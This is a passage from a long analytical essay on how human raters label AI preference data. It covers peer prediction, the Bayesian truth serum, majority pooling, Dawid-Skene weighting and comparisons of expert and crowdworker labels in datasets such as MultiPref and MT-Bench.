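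Many of those labels gave little information. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, examined about 14,500 images from Google's version and found that 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man". Players wrote "building" rather than "terraced house". The game barred words that earlier pairs had agreed on for an image, and more than 10% of these barred words were colours.

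To see how predictable the labels were, the three researchers wrote a program that played the game using only the off-limits words, without the images. It guessed words that usually went with them. Given "car" and "suv", for example, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". In 205 games it matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of the images that had at least one off-limits word. It typed about four words per image, so it had several chances to match. Still, a label that a program can guess without the image adds little information to the earlier labels.

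Obvious words may come to mind first, with or without a reward for matching. Robertson and colleagues had no comparison group whose labels counted without a match, so their data can't show how much the scoring contributed to the obvious labels. The words did become less predictable as a player kept typing. By their measure, a player's fifth and later words were on average about an eighth as likely as the first. Players could give better labels, but a round ended at the first match.

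In Jain and Parkes's theoretical model, each player first chooses between low effort, which brings only common words to mind, and high effort, which brings to mind every word that fits the image, and then decides what order to type them in. When every match earns the same points and players want to match early, choosing low effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Low effort is the best choice even if the partner chooses high effort. If players instead care most about matching on rare words, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium, and under some further assumptions so does high effort.

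Google had tried something similar by awarding between 50 and 150 points depending on how specific a label was. The extra points were probably too few to encourage specific labels. If "tree" has a 60% chance of a match and "oak" has 15%, then "tree" at 50 points is worth 30 on average and "oak" at 150 is worth 22.5. Robertson and colleagues found that a program playing for points and one playing for matches chose the same first word 95% of the time. They proposed scoring each label by how surprising it was given the labels already there, so that "red" would earn little beside "sunset" and "sky" but more beside "face" and "nose".

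### Payments meant to make honesty the best reply

Economists have designed more careful rules, called peer prediction. These also pay a person according to how her answer compares with other people's, but they set the amounts so that honesty is her best reply if everyone else is honest. This works because her own reading is evidence of what others have seen.

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, tested such a rule in 2014 on online workers. Each player imagined being a child at a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be one where 20% of the sweets were M&M's or one where 70% were, and the rest were gummy bears. Every player privately received one sweet and then told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check. In the first version, with three players, he paid each of them according to that claim and the claim of one other player:

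| | Other player says M&M's | Other player says gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| You say M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| You say gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A player who gets M&M's can calculate a 58.9% chance that another player has them too. If the others are honest, telling the truth earns an average of 0.589 × $1.50 + 0.411 × $0.10, or about $0.92, while lying earns about $0.67. A player who gets gummy bears also earns more by being honest, and players in an honest group average $0.91 a round. But if everyone says "M&M's" whatever they received, each player earns $1.50 a round.

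Over 20 rounds, the share of games in which all three players always said "M&M's" rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of games ended with everyone telling the truth. Players averaged $1.13 a round, so the clown paid more than honest answers would have cost him and got less information.

Gao and colleagues then changed the payments to discourage this. When agreeing on either sweet paid the same, players settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, in 36% of games. Some players said in an exit survey that they deliberately picked the sweet that others were more likely to have. The researchers also tried two rules for four players, one that made it unprofitable for everyone to give the same answer and another that paid $0.15 for unanimity when honesty would have earned $0.50. Players mostly stopped giving the same answer, but no game under either rule ended with everyone honest.

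In a final version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout. This supports the view that payment rules can make otherwise honest people conform. But the players on flat pay also had no partners to watch, so pay may not explain the whole difference. In the other versions, players stayed in the same group and saw a summary of the others' claims after each round, which makes coordination much easier than it is for raters who work apart.

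The larger difference from AI rating is effort. Reading the name of a sweet takes none, while checking a 500-word answer about tax law may take half an hour. A rater on flat pay could click at random, and checking her answers against her peers' might stop her. Gao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may suit tasks on which answering honestly is harder than answering strategically. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, gave online workers a content-analysis task under various social and financial incentives. Most of these had weak effects, but workers became more accurate when the scheme combined money with a prompt to think about their peers' answers. Some attention to other people can therefore help when raters would otherwise be careless and most people can get the answer right by trying.

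Much of the theory assumes that each rater observes a plain yes or no and then decides whether to report it. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, argue that people instead hold graded beliefs and turn them into a yes or no using a threshold. They show that well-known payment rules that encourage honest reports in the simpler theory can then fail to do so. Someone who leans only slightly towards B may expect to earn more by reporting A. Such close calls are common in preference data, where both responses usually come from the same model.

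### Rewarding answers that are more common than people expect

Waggoner and Chen also proved that no payment rule can reliably get people to reveal more than common knowledge without checking their answers or assuming something about who knows what. The most promising remedies make such an assumption, namely that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It pays people for accurate predictions. It also scores each answer by how far its popularity exceeds the predictions:

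$$\text{score of an answer} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

Suppose 100 raters compare the two heart-drug responses. Sixty choose A, and they predict on average that 85% of raters will do the same. The other forty noticed a wrong dose in A and choose B, but they know the error is easy to miss, so they predict that 60% will choose A. The average prediction for A is then 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60% = 75%. (The original method averages the predictions slightly differently, but the result here is the same.)

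| Response | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | −0.32 |
| B | 40% | 25% | +0.68 |

The raters who reported the error now earn more than those who missed it, even though they are the minority. A rater doesn't need to see these totals to benefit from honesty. If she has noticed the error, she has reason to think others have too, so she should expect B to do better than the average rater predicts.

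One can also use the same figures to decide which label to keep. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted, which here is B. Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted and wins. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because both groups are about equally sure.

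Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction ranged from 48% on state capitals to 14% on general knowledge. The general-knowledge study was the only one to use workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On 81% of its questions, the average prediction was close to an even split, which gave the rule little opportunity to overturn the majority.

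The art study is also evidence against blaming payment for all conformity. Art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the panel's majority was right only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues explain this without any reward for agreement. Each professional knows that expensive works are rare and sensibly leans towards a low price when unsure, and the vote then counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. A panel of specialists can therefore favour the safe answer even when its members have no incentive to agree.

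For AI labels, the most serious obstacle is the number of raters. With three raters per pair, a typical number, a single vote for B is 33% of the total, which exceeds a prediction of 25%. Even if each rater had exactly the predicted 75% chance of choosing A, at least one of the three would choose B 58% of the time, and the rule would then pick B, often because of a misclick. Predictions also take time to collect, and a rater who wants B to win can predict too few votes for it, although the truth serum's payment for accuracy discourages this. The rule can't help if nobody noticed the wrong dose. It also makes little sense for matters of taste, where a minority isn't right just because it is larger than predicted.

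There is some evidence that the payments change what people report. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. But an invented brand is unfamiliar to everyone, so this tests whether people will stop bluffing. It is less clear whether a rater would trust the formula enough to disagree alone with a majority she thinks is wrong.

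### Screening and hidden test questions

AI developers have mostly used simpler checks. Coyne recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices in research they published in 2022. OpenAI tested applicants on how often they agreed with its researchers and set a soft cut-off of 75%. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It banned a few who did very poor work but did not filter the rest by agreement, hoping that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking.

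OpenAI said it was aligning its model to its researchers' preferences, so a test of agreement with those researchers is reasonable for questions of tone or company policy. It works less well for facts that the researchers don't know. Suppose a fifth of the test concerns medicine, and an applicant with medical training matches the researchers on 80% of the other items but only 20% of the medical ones, because she sees errors they missed. She scores 68% and falls below the cut-off. If she instead gave the medical answers she expected from the researchers, and matched them 80% of the time there too, she would score 80% and pass.

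This kind of screening selects people who already think like the researchers, but it doesn't by itself reward them for conforming later. Anthropic also discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which Coyne argues diluted their own judgement. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention another team that relied on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts. Agreement with experts is probably a better screen for factual work, provided the experts know the subjects being rated.

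Hidden test questions let a company keep checking raters after hiring them. The company mixes items with known answers into the queue, and raters can't tell which ones are tests. If the known answers are correct, these items reward accuracy. They don't need to be the only check. The rater in the opening example, who is 70% sure of B and expects 60% of her peers to say A, does better by answering B when more than a third of the checks compare her with the correct answer instead of a peer.

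Writing the answer key for test items is difficult. The easiest items to write are those on which nobody disagrees, but raters may learn to recognise these and answer honestly only on them. For harder items, the company needs a specialist to write the key. Without one, the test measures whether raters can predict the key-writer's mistakes. For example, if the company requires raters to match the key on 97% of test items, a rater who disagrees with it on four out of 100 fails, even if she was right about all four.

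### Consensus meetings and what agreement then measures

Some checks require raters to meet and settle differences in their ratings. A GlobalLogic worker in Bansal's article on casilli.fr said that other raters receive the same cases after she submits her ratings, and that the raters meet if their ratings differ. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Bansal that such collaboration can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group.

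This is one anonymous worker's account, and it doesn't show how often such pressure occurs. A meeting could also let a specialist explain the drug interaction that the others missed. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) favour discussion for this reason in *The Consensus Trap*, their review of 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. They cite work on hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement can reach 71% and local experts can resolve it by explaining the context.

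However, treating agreement reached in a meeting as evidence of quality is risky. Suppose two raters independently agree on 70 of 100 pairs and then meet about the other 30. If the company saves only the final labels, its records show 100% agreement. If the more forceful rater won every argument but was right only half the time, the labels on those 30 pairs are no more accurate than coin flips. A company could avoid much of this problem by saving each rater's first answer and reasons, and by measuring agreement before the raters talk.

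Munir and colleagues argue more broadly that a team can get a high agreement score by removing the raters or labels that differ, so the score measures how much disagreement the team removed. This goes a little too far, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement legitimately. But you can't tell from the score alone whether a team explained the task better or dismissed the raters who disagreed. Coyne adds that low agreement isn't a fault when raters are there to represent the public, since members of the public disagree with one another.

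The review also describes how insecure pay affects workers before any formal check. Workers in poorer countries who fear that a client won't pay them try to guess what the client wants and suppress their own view of, for example, what counts as offensive in their culture. Some studies the review covers found that volunteers labelled specialised data more accurately than paid workers did. Munir and colleagues attribute this to motivation, but volunteers may also know more about a subject they care enough to work on for free. Their review is thematic and doesn't estimate the size of pay's effect.

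### Whether breadth still matters under better rules

A company can change its rules faster than it can retrain its raters, so it is worth knowing how much of the problem would remain. Let *p* be a rater's confidence that B is right and *q* the share of her peers she expects to say A, both above one half. If some of the company's checks compare her with the correct answer and the rest with a peer, she does better by answering B when the share that use the correct answer is more than

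$$\frac{2q - 1}{(2q - 1) + (2p - 1)}$$

| Rater | Confidence in B (*p*) | Peers she expects to say A (*q*) | Checks that must use the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers many subjects | 55% | 60% | 67% |
| Opening example | 70% | 60% | 33% |
| Specialist, ordinary item | 95% | 60% | 18% |
| Specialist, error that few others notice | 95% | 80% | 40% |

A rater who covers many subjects needs far more protection from peer pressure than a specialist does, because she has less private knowledge to weigh against it. This would be true even if she were no more timid than the specialist and cared no more about her career. The last row shows why specialists still need some protection, especially on the errors a company would hire them to catch.

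If studying too many subjects leaves the broad rater only 45% sure of B, she will think A is more likely to be right, and she will say so under flat pay, hidden tests or the truth serum. No payment rule that rewards honest answers will make her choose B. The company would have to give her more knowledge or time, or send the item to someone else.

Rules that reward only agreement can also hide the effect of breadth. If every check compares raters with their peers, the broad rater and the specialist both do best by answering A, even though they know different things. A researcher who compared their labels under these rules might find no difference and conclude that breadth is harmless. The difference would appear only once the specialist could say what she knew without being penalized for disagreeing.

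## The view that pooled generalist judgements are good enough

Developers often collect labels from several raters for each item. On this view, a generalist can know much less than a specialist and still be useful, because raters' separate mistakes tend to cancel out. A developer with a question about chemotherapy could do without an oncologist if it had enough raters who are right more often than wrong and who make mistakes for different reasons.

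### How a majority can beat a specialist

Suppose five raters compare two responses, and each picks the better one 65% of the time. If they err independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is

$$10(0.65)^3(0.35)^2 + 5(0.65)^4(0.35) + (0.65)^5 \approx 0.76$$

A specialist who is right 80% of the time still beats them. A majority vote of seven such raters would match her, and a majority vote of nine would be right 83% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a larger group has a more accurate majority, and with enough voters the majority is almost always right. Coyne offers this kind of reasoning as a possible defence of majority labels on factual questions.

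The comparison is slightly biased towards generalists. With the usual three raters per pair, the generalist majority is right only 72% of the time. Pooling also helps specialists, since three who are each right 80% of the time have a majority that is right 90% of the time. The case for generalists therefore rests partly on their lower pay.

Pooling also helps only if each rater is right more than half the time. If a fluent wrong answer fools people slightly more often than not, adding raters makes the labels worse. When each rater is right 45% of the time, a majority of five is right 41% of the time and a majority of nine 38%.

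### Early evidence from cheap online labels

The best-known evidence for pooling comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid Mechanical Turk workers to redo five language tasks that experts had already labelled, with ten workers per item. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative each headline was overall. The researchers then calculated how many workers' ratings they had to average to match the experts as closely as a single expert did.

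The number of workers needed averaged four but varied widely by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. Even ten were not enough for fear. The 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total.

In another task, workers decided which of three meanings the word "president" had in 177 passages. The majority's choice differed from the experts' label only once. In that case, nine of the ten workers voted against the experts' label, which wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

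Snow and colleagues also trained simple systems to predict the headline ratings. On five of the seven scales, a system trained on one worker's rating per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggest this was because each set of worker ratings could come from several people, so no one person's biases affected the whole set.

These are strong results, but the researchers chose tasks that they thought non-experts could learn. Most people who read English can tell a head of state from a company director, but they can't learn drug interactions from a short set of instructions. The study doesn't show how many untrained people it would take to match one pharmacist.

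### When raters share a mistake

If all five raters choose the longer response, and the longer response is better 65% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. Fifty raters using the same rule would do no better. Any three of the five using it are enough to set the panel's accuracy at 65%, because they form a majority. If only two use it, the panel is exactly as accurate as three independent raters.

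Raters can also share mistakes without relying on a single cue. Suppose 30% of items are deceptive, such as a confident answer with a subtle error, and each rater judges only 30% of those correctly but 80% of the rest. Each rater is still right on 65% of items overall.

| Raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 30% of items deceptive | Majority right, all follow one cue |
|---|---|---|---|
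| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 65% |
| 5 | 76% | 71% | 65% |
| 9 | 83% | 72% | 65% |

When some items are deceptive, a larger panel's accuracy gets closer to 70%, the share of items that are ordinary, and never reaches the specialist's 80%. Extra raters make the panel more reliably right about ordinary items but more reliably wrong about deceptive ones, such as the $100,000 work that most of the art professionals undervalued. A developer who knew only that its raters were right 65% of the time couldn't tell how much a larger panel would help.

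Deference can make a pooled judgement less accurate even when it makes each rater more accurate. Suppose each rater's own reading is right 60% of the time, and the answer that looks popular is right 65% of the time. Each rater does better by choosing the popular-looking answer. But if nine raters all do this, their majority is right only 65% of the time, compared with 73% if they judge independently.

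The damage grows with the number of subjects each rater covers. In the earlier weighting model, a rater with sixteen subjects put only a third of the weight (*w*) on her own reading. If a developer averages the scores of *n* such raters, the errors in their own readings shrink, but the error in the consensus stays, because every score contains it:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \frac{(1-w)^2}{\text{precision of consensus}} + \frac{w^2}{n \times \text{precision of own reading}}$$

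| Raters averaged | Error, sixteen subjects each, own readings only | Error, sixteen subjects each, all defer | Error, one subject each, all defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

Deference still helps a pool of three raters, makes no difference with four, and roughly doubles the error with nine. Raters who cover one subject hardly have this problem because they put little weight on the consensus. Pooling can therefore make up for what broad raters don't know, but a large pool does this much better if the raters report their own readings. The model assumes that all the raters have the same consensus in mind. If they guessed it differently, some of the errors in their guesses would cancel as well.

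### Weighting raters by their estimated errors

A simple majority gives a careless rater the same vote as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. They were writing about mistakes in patient records, but the method suits any labels that several people give to the same items, and the crowdsourcing company Toloka documents a software version of it. It works like this:

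1. Guess the correct label for every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate how often she makes each kind of error.
3. Use the estimated error rates to recalculate how probable each label is, giving more weight to raters who err less.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest case, with two equally common labels, a rater who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A specialist who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and a generalist who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62. The specialist therefore outvotes two generalists who disagree with her, but not three.

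The full method can also correct for some safe defaults, because it estimates errors separately for each label. Suppose a rater marks 98% of safe responses as safe, but also 70% of harmful ones. Her "safe" labels are weak evidence, since she is only 1.4 times as likely to give one to a safe response as to a harmful one. But she is 15 times as likely to give a "harmful" label to a harmful response as to a safe one, so the method gives those rare labels much more weight.

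This works only if the other raters don't share the habit. A panel might have four generalists who always choose the longer response, which is better 65% of the time, and a specialist who is right 80% of the time whatever the length. The four always agree, so the initial guess is always the longer response. Measured against that guess, the generalists are never wrong, while the specialist agrees with it only 59% of the time (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35), so the method rates her as little better than chance. Repeating the steps doesn't help. The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another on items with the same correct label, but these four always make the same mistakes.

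Snow and colleagues used a small set of expert labels to estimate their workers' errors instead. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they put events in order. In the panel above, expert labels would correctly show that the generalists are right 65% of the time and the specialist 80%. But the generalists' four votes would still have a combined weight of 2.48 against her 1.39, so the longer response would win every time. The developer would also have to notice that the generalists vote together and count their four votes as one.

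A more varied panel might help, so de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, recommend pooling labels from language models made by different developers. They prefer a simple majority vote to Dawid and Skene's method, citing evidence that majority voting does better with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. However, they estimate each model's skill by how often it matches the majority, so a model that shared the others' mistakes would also look skilled.

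### How well majority labels fit experts and raters

A German study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of shared mistakes among six crowdworkers who labelled TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. An expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. Marking every comment as not hostile would have matched the majority on 68.3%, so the raw figure somewhat overstates the agreement, but kappa was still a respectable 0.73.

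The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the 81 comments where the crowd was unanimous, and on 71.8% of the 39 where it was split. If the crowdworkers had often made the same mistake, the expert should have rejected many of their unanimous labels, but the expert rejected only three.

The crowd had some help from how Hakimi and colleagues worded the task and chose whose labels to keep. In a pilot, ten other workers answered a single question about whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and they barely agreed (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.175). The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. They also dropped one worker who passed the attention checks but seldom agreed with the others about negative portrayal. That worker may have been careless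 or may have held a minority view.

The comments were short, and the expert followed the same instructions as the crowd, so the task probably needed careful reading more than special knowledge. The next section covers a harder test, preference data that both experts and crowdworkers rated. Pooling could not improve the labels on the 3,800 comments in the human training set, because each had only one label.

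A majority label can match an expert's label and still agree poorly with the labels many individual raters gave. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual raters' labels with the majority label in datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. For sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 raters had very low agreement with it. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, while differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant.

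The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. Sentiment raters labelled only about 40 items each on average, so some of the low scores are probably due to chance. But each rater's own vote counted towards the majority, which inflated the measured agreement.

A low score means different things for different items. If a rater finds a comment disgusting and others don't, she may simply have a different opinion, which outvoting her would hide. But a rater who alone rejects a drug dose is either careless or the only one who knows the subject. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge dataset makers to publish each rater's labels so that users can decide how to combine them. Individual labels would also let a developer look for raters who always vote together.

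### Whether specialists are as reliable as they seem

The case for pooling generalists is stronger if specialists are overrated. The best-known evidence for this comes from political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to estimate how likely events were, both inside and outside their own fields, and had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that the experts barely outperformed informed non-experts, if at all. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that they were as accurate outside their own fields as within them. Events that the experts were 90% confident would happen did so about 70% of the time, according to Tetlock's interview in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book,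 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

The more accurate experts differed from the others mainly in how they thought. Tetlock called them foxes and the others hedgehogs, after an ancient Greek line that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. He and Dan Gardner describe hedgehogs in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) as people who use one analytical tool in many domains and are far more likely to call something certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves. Tetlock says in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that knowledge could even make hedgehogs' long-term forecasts worse, because they used it selectively to justify more extreme predictions.

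Tetlock's hedgehogs and foxes differ in how they think, but not necessarily in how many subjects they cover. A hedgehog who applies one theory to every subject may cover a great many, and a cardiologist who weighs many kinds of evidence about hearts is both a specialist and a fox. Tetlock's result therefore provides little evidence about how many subjects a rater should cover.

It also doesn't show that people can judge well without knowledge. The non-experts who did about as well as the experts were informed, and the Cato Unbound essay suggests that extra knowledge stops helping much at around the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers. A rater who has never heard of a drug knows far less about medicine than such a reader knows about politics. Forecasting a revolution is also very different from checking a dose, which a pharmacist can look up. Even in politics, specialists sometimes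 do best. Asked about the Iraq War in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) said that regional experts had been the most accurate.

Hedgehogs can still be useful in a pool. Tschoegl and Armstrong argue that people who use forecasts want to know the range of plausible outcomes, and that a hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus becomes a redundant fox. Their rule of thumb is to average the forecasts of four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. Similarly, a less accurate rater could add more to a pool than a more accurate one who repeats what everyone else said. Tschoegl and Armstrong also warn that experts in unstructured groups become more confident without becoming more accurate, which is another reason to collect labels before raters meet.

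Specialists may also claim knowledge they don't have. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of financial concepts that don't exist, regardless of how much they actually knew. The pattern was specific to the subject, so people who felt knowledgeable about biology were more likely to overclaim about biology.

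But *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), which combined 17 studies by the same researchers, found that people who actually knew more about a topic overclaimed less. The protection was modest, and it was strongest among people who considered themselves experts. The riskiest rater is therefore probably someone with an expert's confidence but not the knowledge, such as a physicist whom a company calls an expert rater and then asks to rate answers about contract law. Including a few invented terms in a screening test might help identify such people.

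Overclaiming is also likely to damage pooled judgements less than deference does. When overconfident specialists misjudge an answer for different reasons, their errors may cancel out, but raters who defer to the same expected answer will all make the same error if that answer is wrong.

### What the rater is there to do

Whether a developer needs specialist knowledge depends on the purpose of the label. Coyne argues that his three roles for raters (extension, evidence and authority) call for different people. The table applies his recommendations to his examples.

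| Question | Rater's role | Whom to choose | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Somebody is wrong |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about the community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided |
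| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | People who judge as the designers would | Somebody has misread the designers |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | A random, representative group | People disagree and need a fair way to settle it |

For the dose, a developer should favour people with the relevant expertise and may exclude everyone else. For the song lyrics, a cross-section of the public would be a better choice than a panel of linguists, and a generalist's lack of training doesn't matter. Coyne also recommends recording what share of people object, because a majority label reduces a 55–45 split to a yes.

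Generalists don't automatically speak for the public. In Coyne's account, annotators have that authority only as a random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to be bound by, and a company can't give it to a lone annotator just by hiring her. Many companies instead choose raters by their degrees, their price or their agreement with the company's researchers. A developer that removes raters for disagreeing with its staff can't defend the remaining labels as the public's choice.

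A single response can also raise several of these questions at once. Someone rating an answer about chemotherapy may have to judge the dose, the tone and the advice on whether to continue treatment. If she gives only one preference label, she has to trade these off, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them decided the label. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, each with its own raters, checks and way of combining votes. A generalist could rate the tone while a pharmacist checked the dose. The generalist would also have less reason to defer, because she would no longer have to judge the dose.

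This would take more work, and the developer would still have to decide how to weigh a better tone against a worse dose. Coyne acknowledges that his proposal leaves this open, but points out that any single reward score already contains such a weighting, even if nobody chose it.

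## What happens when specialists and generalists rate the same items

Most of the evidence so far comes from other professions, or from tasks that any careful reader could do. A more direct test is to compare the labels that specialists and generalists give the same AI responses. If generalists fall back on safe answers more often, they should agree with one another more than specialists do, choose more ties, and show a stronger preference for responses that look popular.

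### MultiPref and its experts

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between two AI responses. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, either calling a tie or choosing the response they preferred and rating it clearly or slightly better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. The experts were therefore chosen for their credentials, which don't guarantee that someone can judge a particular answer.

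The prompts come mainly from real users. Examples in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) include a request to explain Schrödinger's cat and a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Judging advice on necklaces doesn't require a graduate degree, so specialists and generalists are equally qualified on many items. The differences between the two groups are therefore probably smaller than they would be on medicine or law alone.

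Data in which specialists and generalists rate the same items is rare. PRISM, a preference dataset, had only one participant per conversation, so no two people rated the same item. HelpSteer2 originally included only combined scores, which hid who gave each rating, but Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ratings.

### How often the two groups choose different winners

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts' and crowdworkers' labels on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these items (about 680). They named opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265). On the other 415 or so, one group agreed on a tie while the other agreed on a winner.

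Chance alone could produce a difference about this large between experts and crowdworkers, because groups of only two raters will often differ even when their tastes are identical. Suppose every rater, expert or crowdworker, had a 65% chance of choosing the more popular response, a 20% chance of calling a tie and a 15% chance of choosing the other response. Two raters would then agree on 48.5% of items. Where the expert pair and the crowdworker pair were each unanimous, the two pairs would choose different labels on 23% of items and opposite winners on 8%. These figures are close to Jha's.

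That doesn't show that the real groups are alike, because real items vary in difficulty. Pairs of raters are more often unanimous on easy items, where chance reversals should be rarer. But Jha's 9.2% needs a baseline. A researcher could get one by regrouping the four raters on each item into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and counting how often the pairs name opposite winners. If they do so just as often as the original pairs, expertise isn't the reason.

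Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, gives another reason for caution. It contains human votes on six other models, and the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts rated some of the same items. Each group was unanimous within itself on 246 of these items, but the two groups' labels differed on 30.5% of them, and the groups chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Two groups with some claim to expertise therefore differed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

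Zhang and colleagues found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs, and sorted a sample of these by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements, formatting to 20% and an ambiguous prompt to 20%. Errors in a response, such as invented facts, contributed to only 14%. These figures cover disagreements among all four raters, so the share involving errors could be higher where experts oppose crowdworkers. Still, it seems unlikely that in most of the 265 reversals an expert caught a mistake that the crowdworkers missed.

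### Why model rankings stayed the same

Developers also use preference labels to rank models. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers', and got the same order both times. The same happened with the six models in MT-Bench.

A ranking of models can stay the same even when many labels change, because changes that help a model on some items can offset changes that hurt it on others. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. One pair of models adjacent in the ranking was 11.1 points apart, but the other four gaps were under 3 points. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates they had a 38% chance of swapping places.

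When more models fall in the same range, the gaps between them shrink. Jha estimates the chance that switching groups would change at least one model's position at 28% for a ranking of six models, 86% for ten and over 99.9% for twenty. This assumes that the shifts are independent across models and roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with only six models. Still, a stable ranking of a few models is weak evidence that it doesn't matter who labels each item.

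### What to do when the two raters disagree

The two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so giving every item a single expert label requires a rule for settling about half of them. The choice of rule can also affect whether experts and crowdworkers appear to agree. Suppose both experts choose response B, while one crowdworker chooses A and the other chooses B. If splits are recorded as ties, the expert label is B and the crowd label is a tie. If splits are recorded as A, the two labels are opposite, and if they are recorded as B, the labels match.

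Jha tried several rules:

| When two raters in a group disagree | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Favour A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
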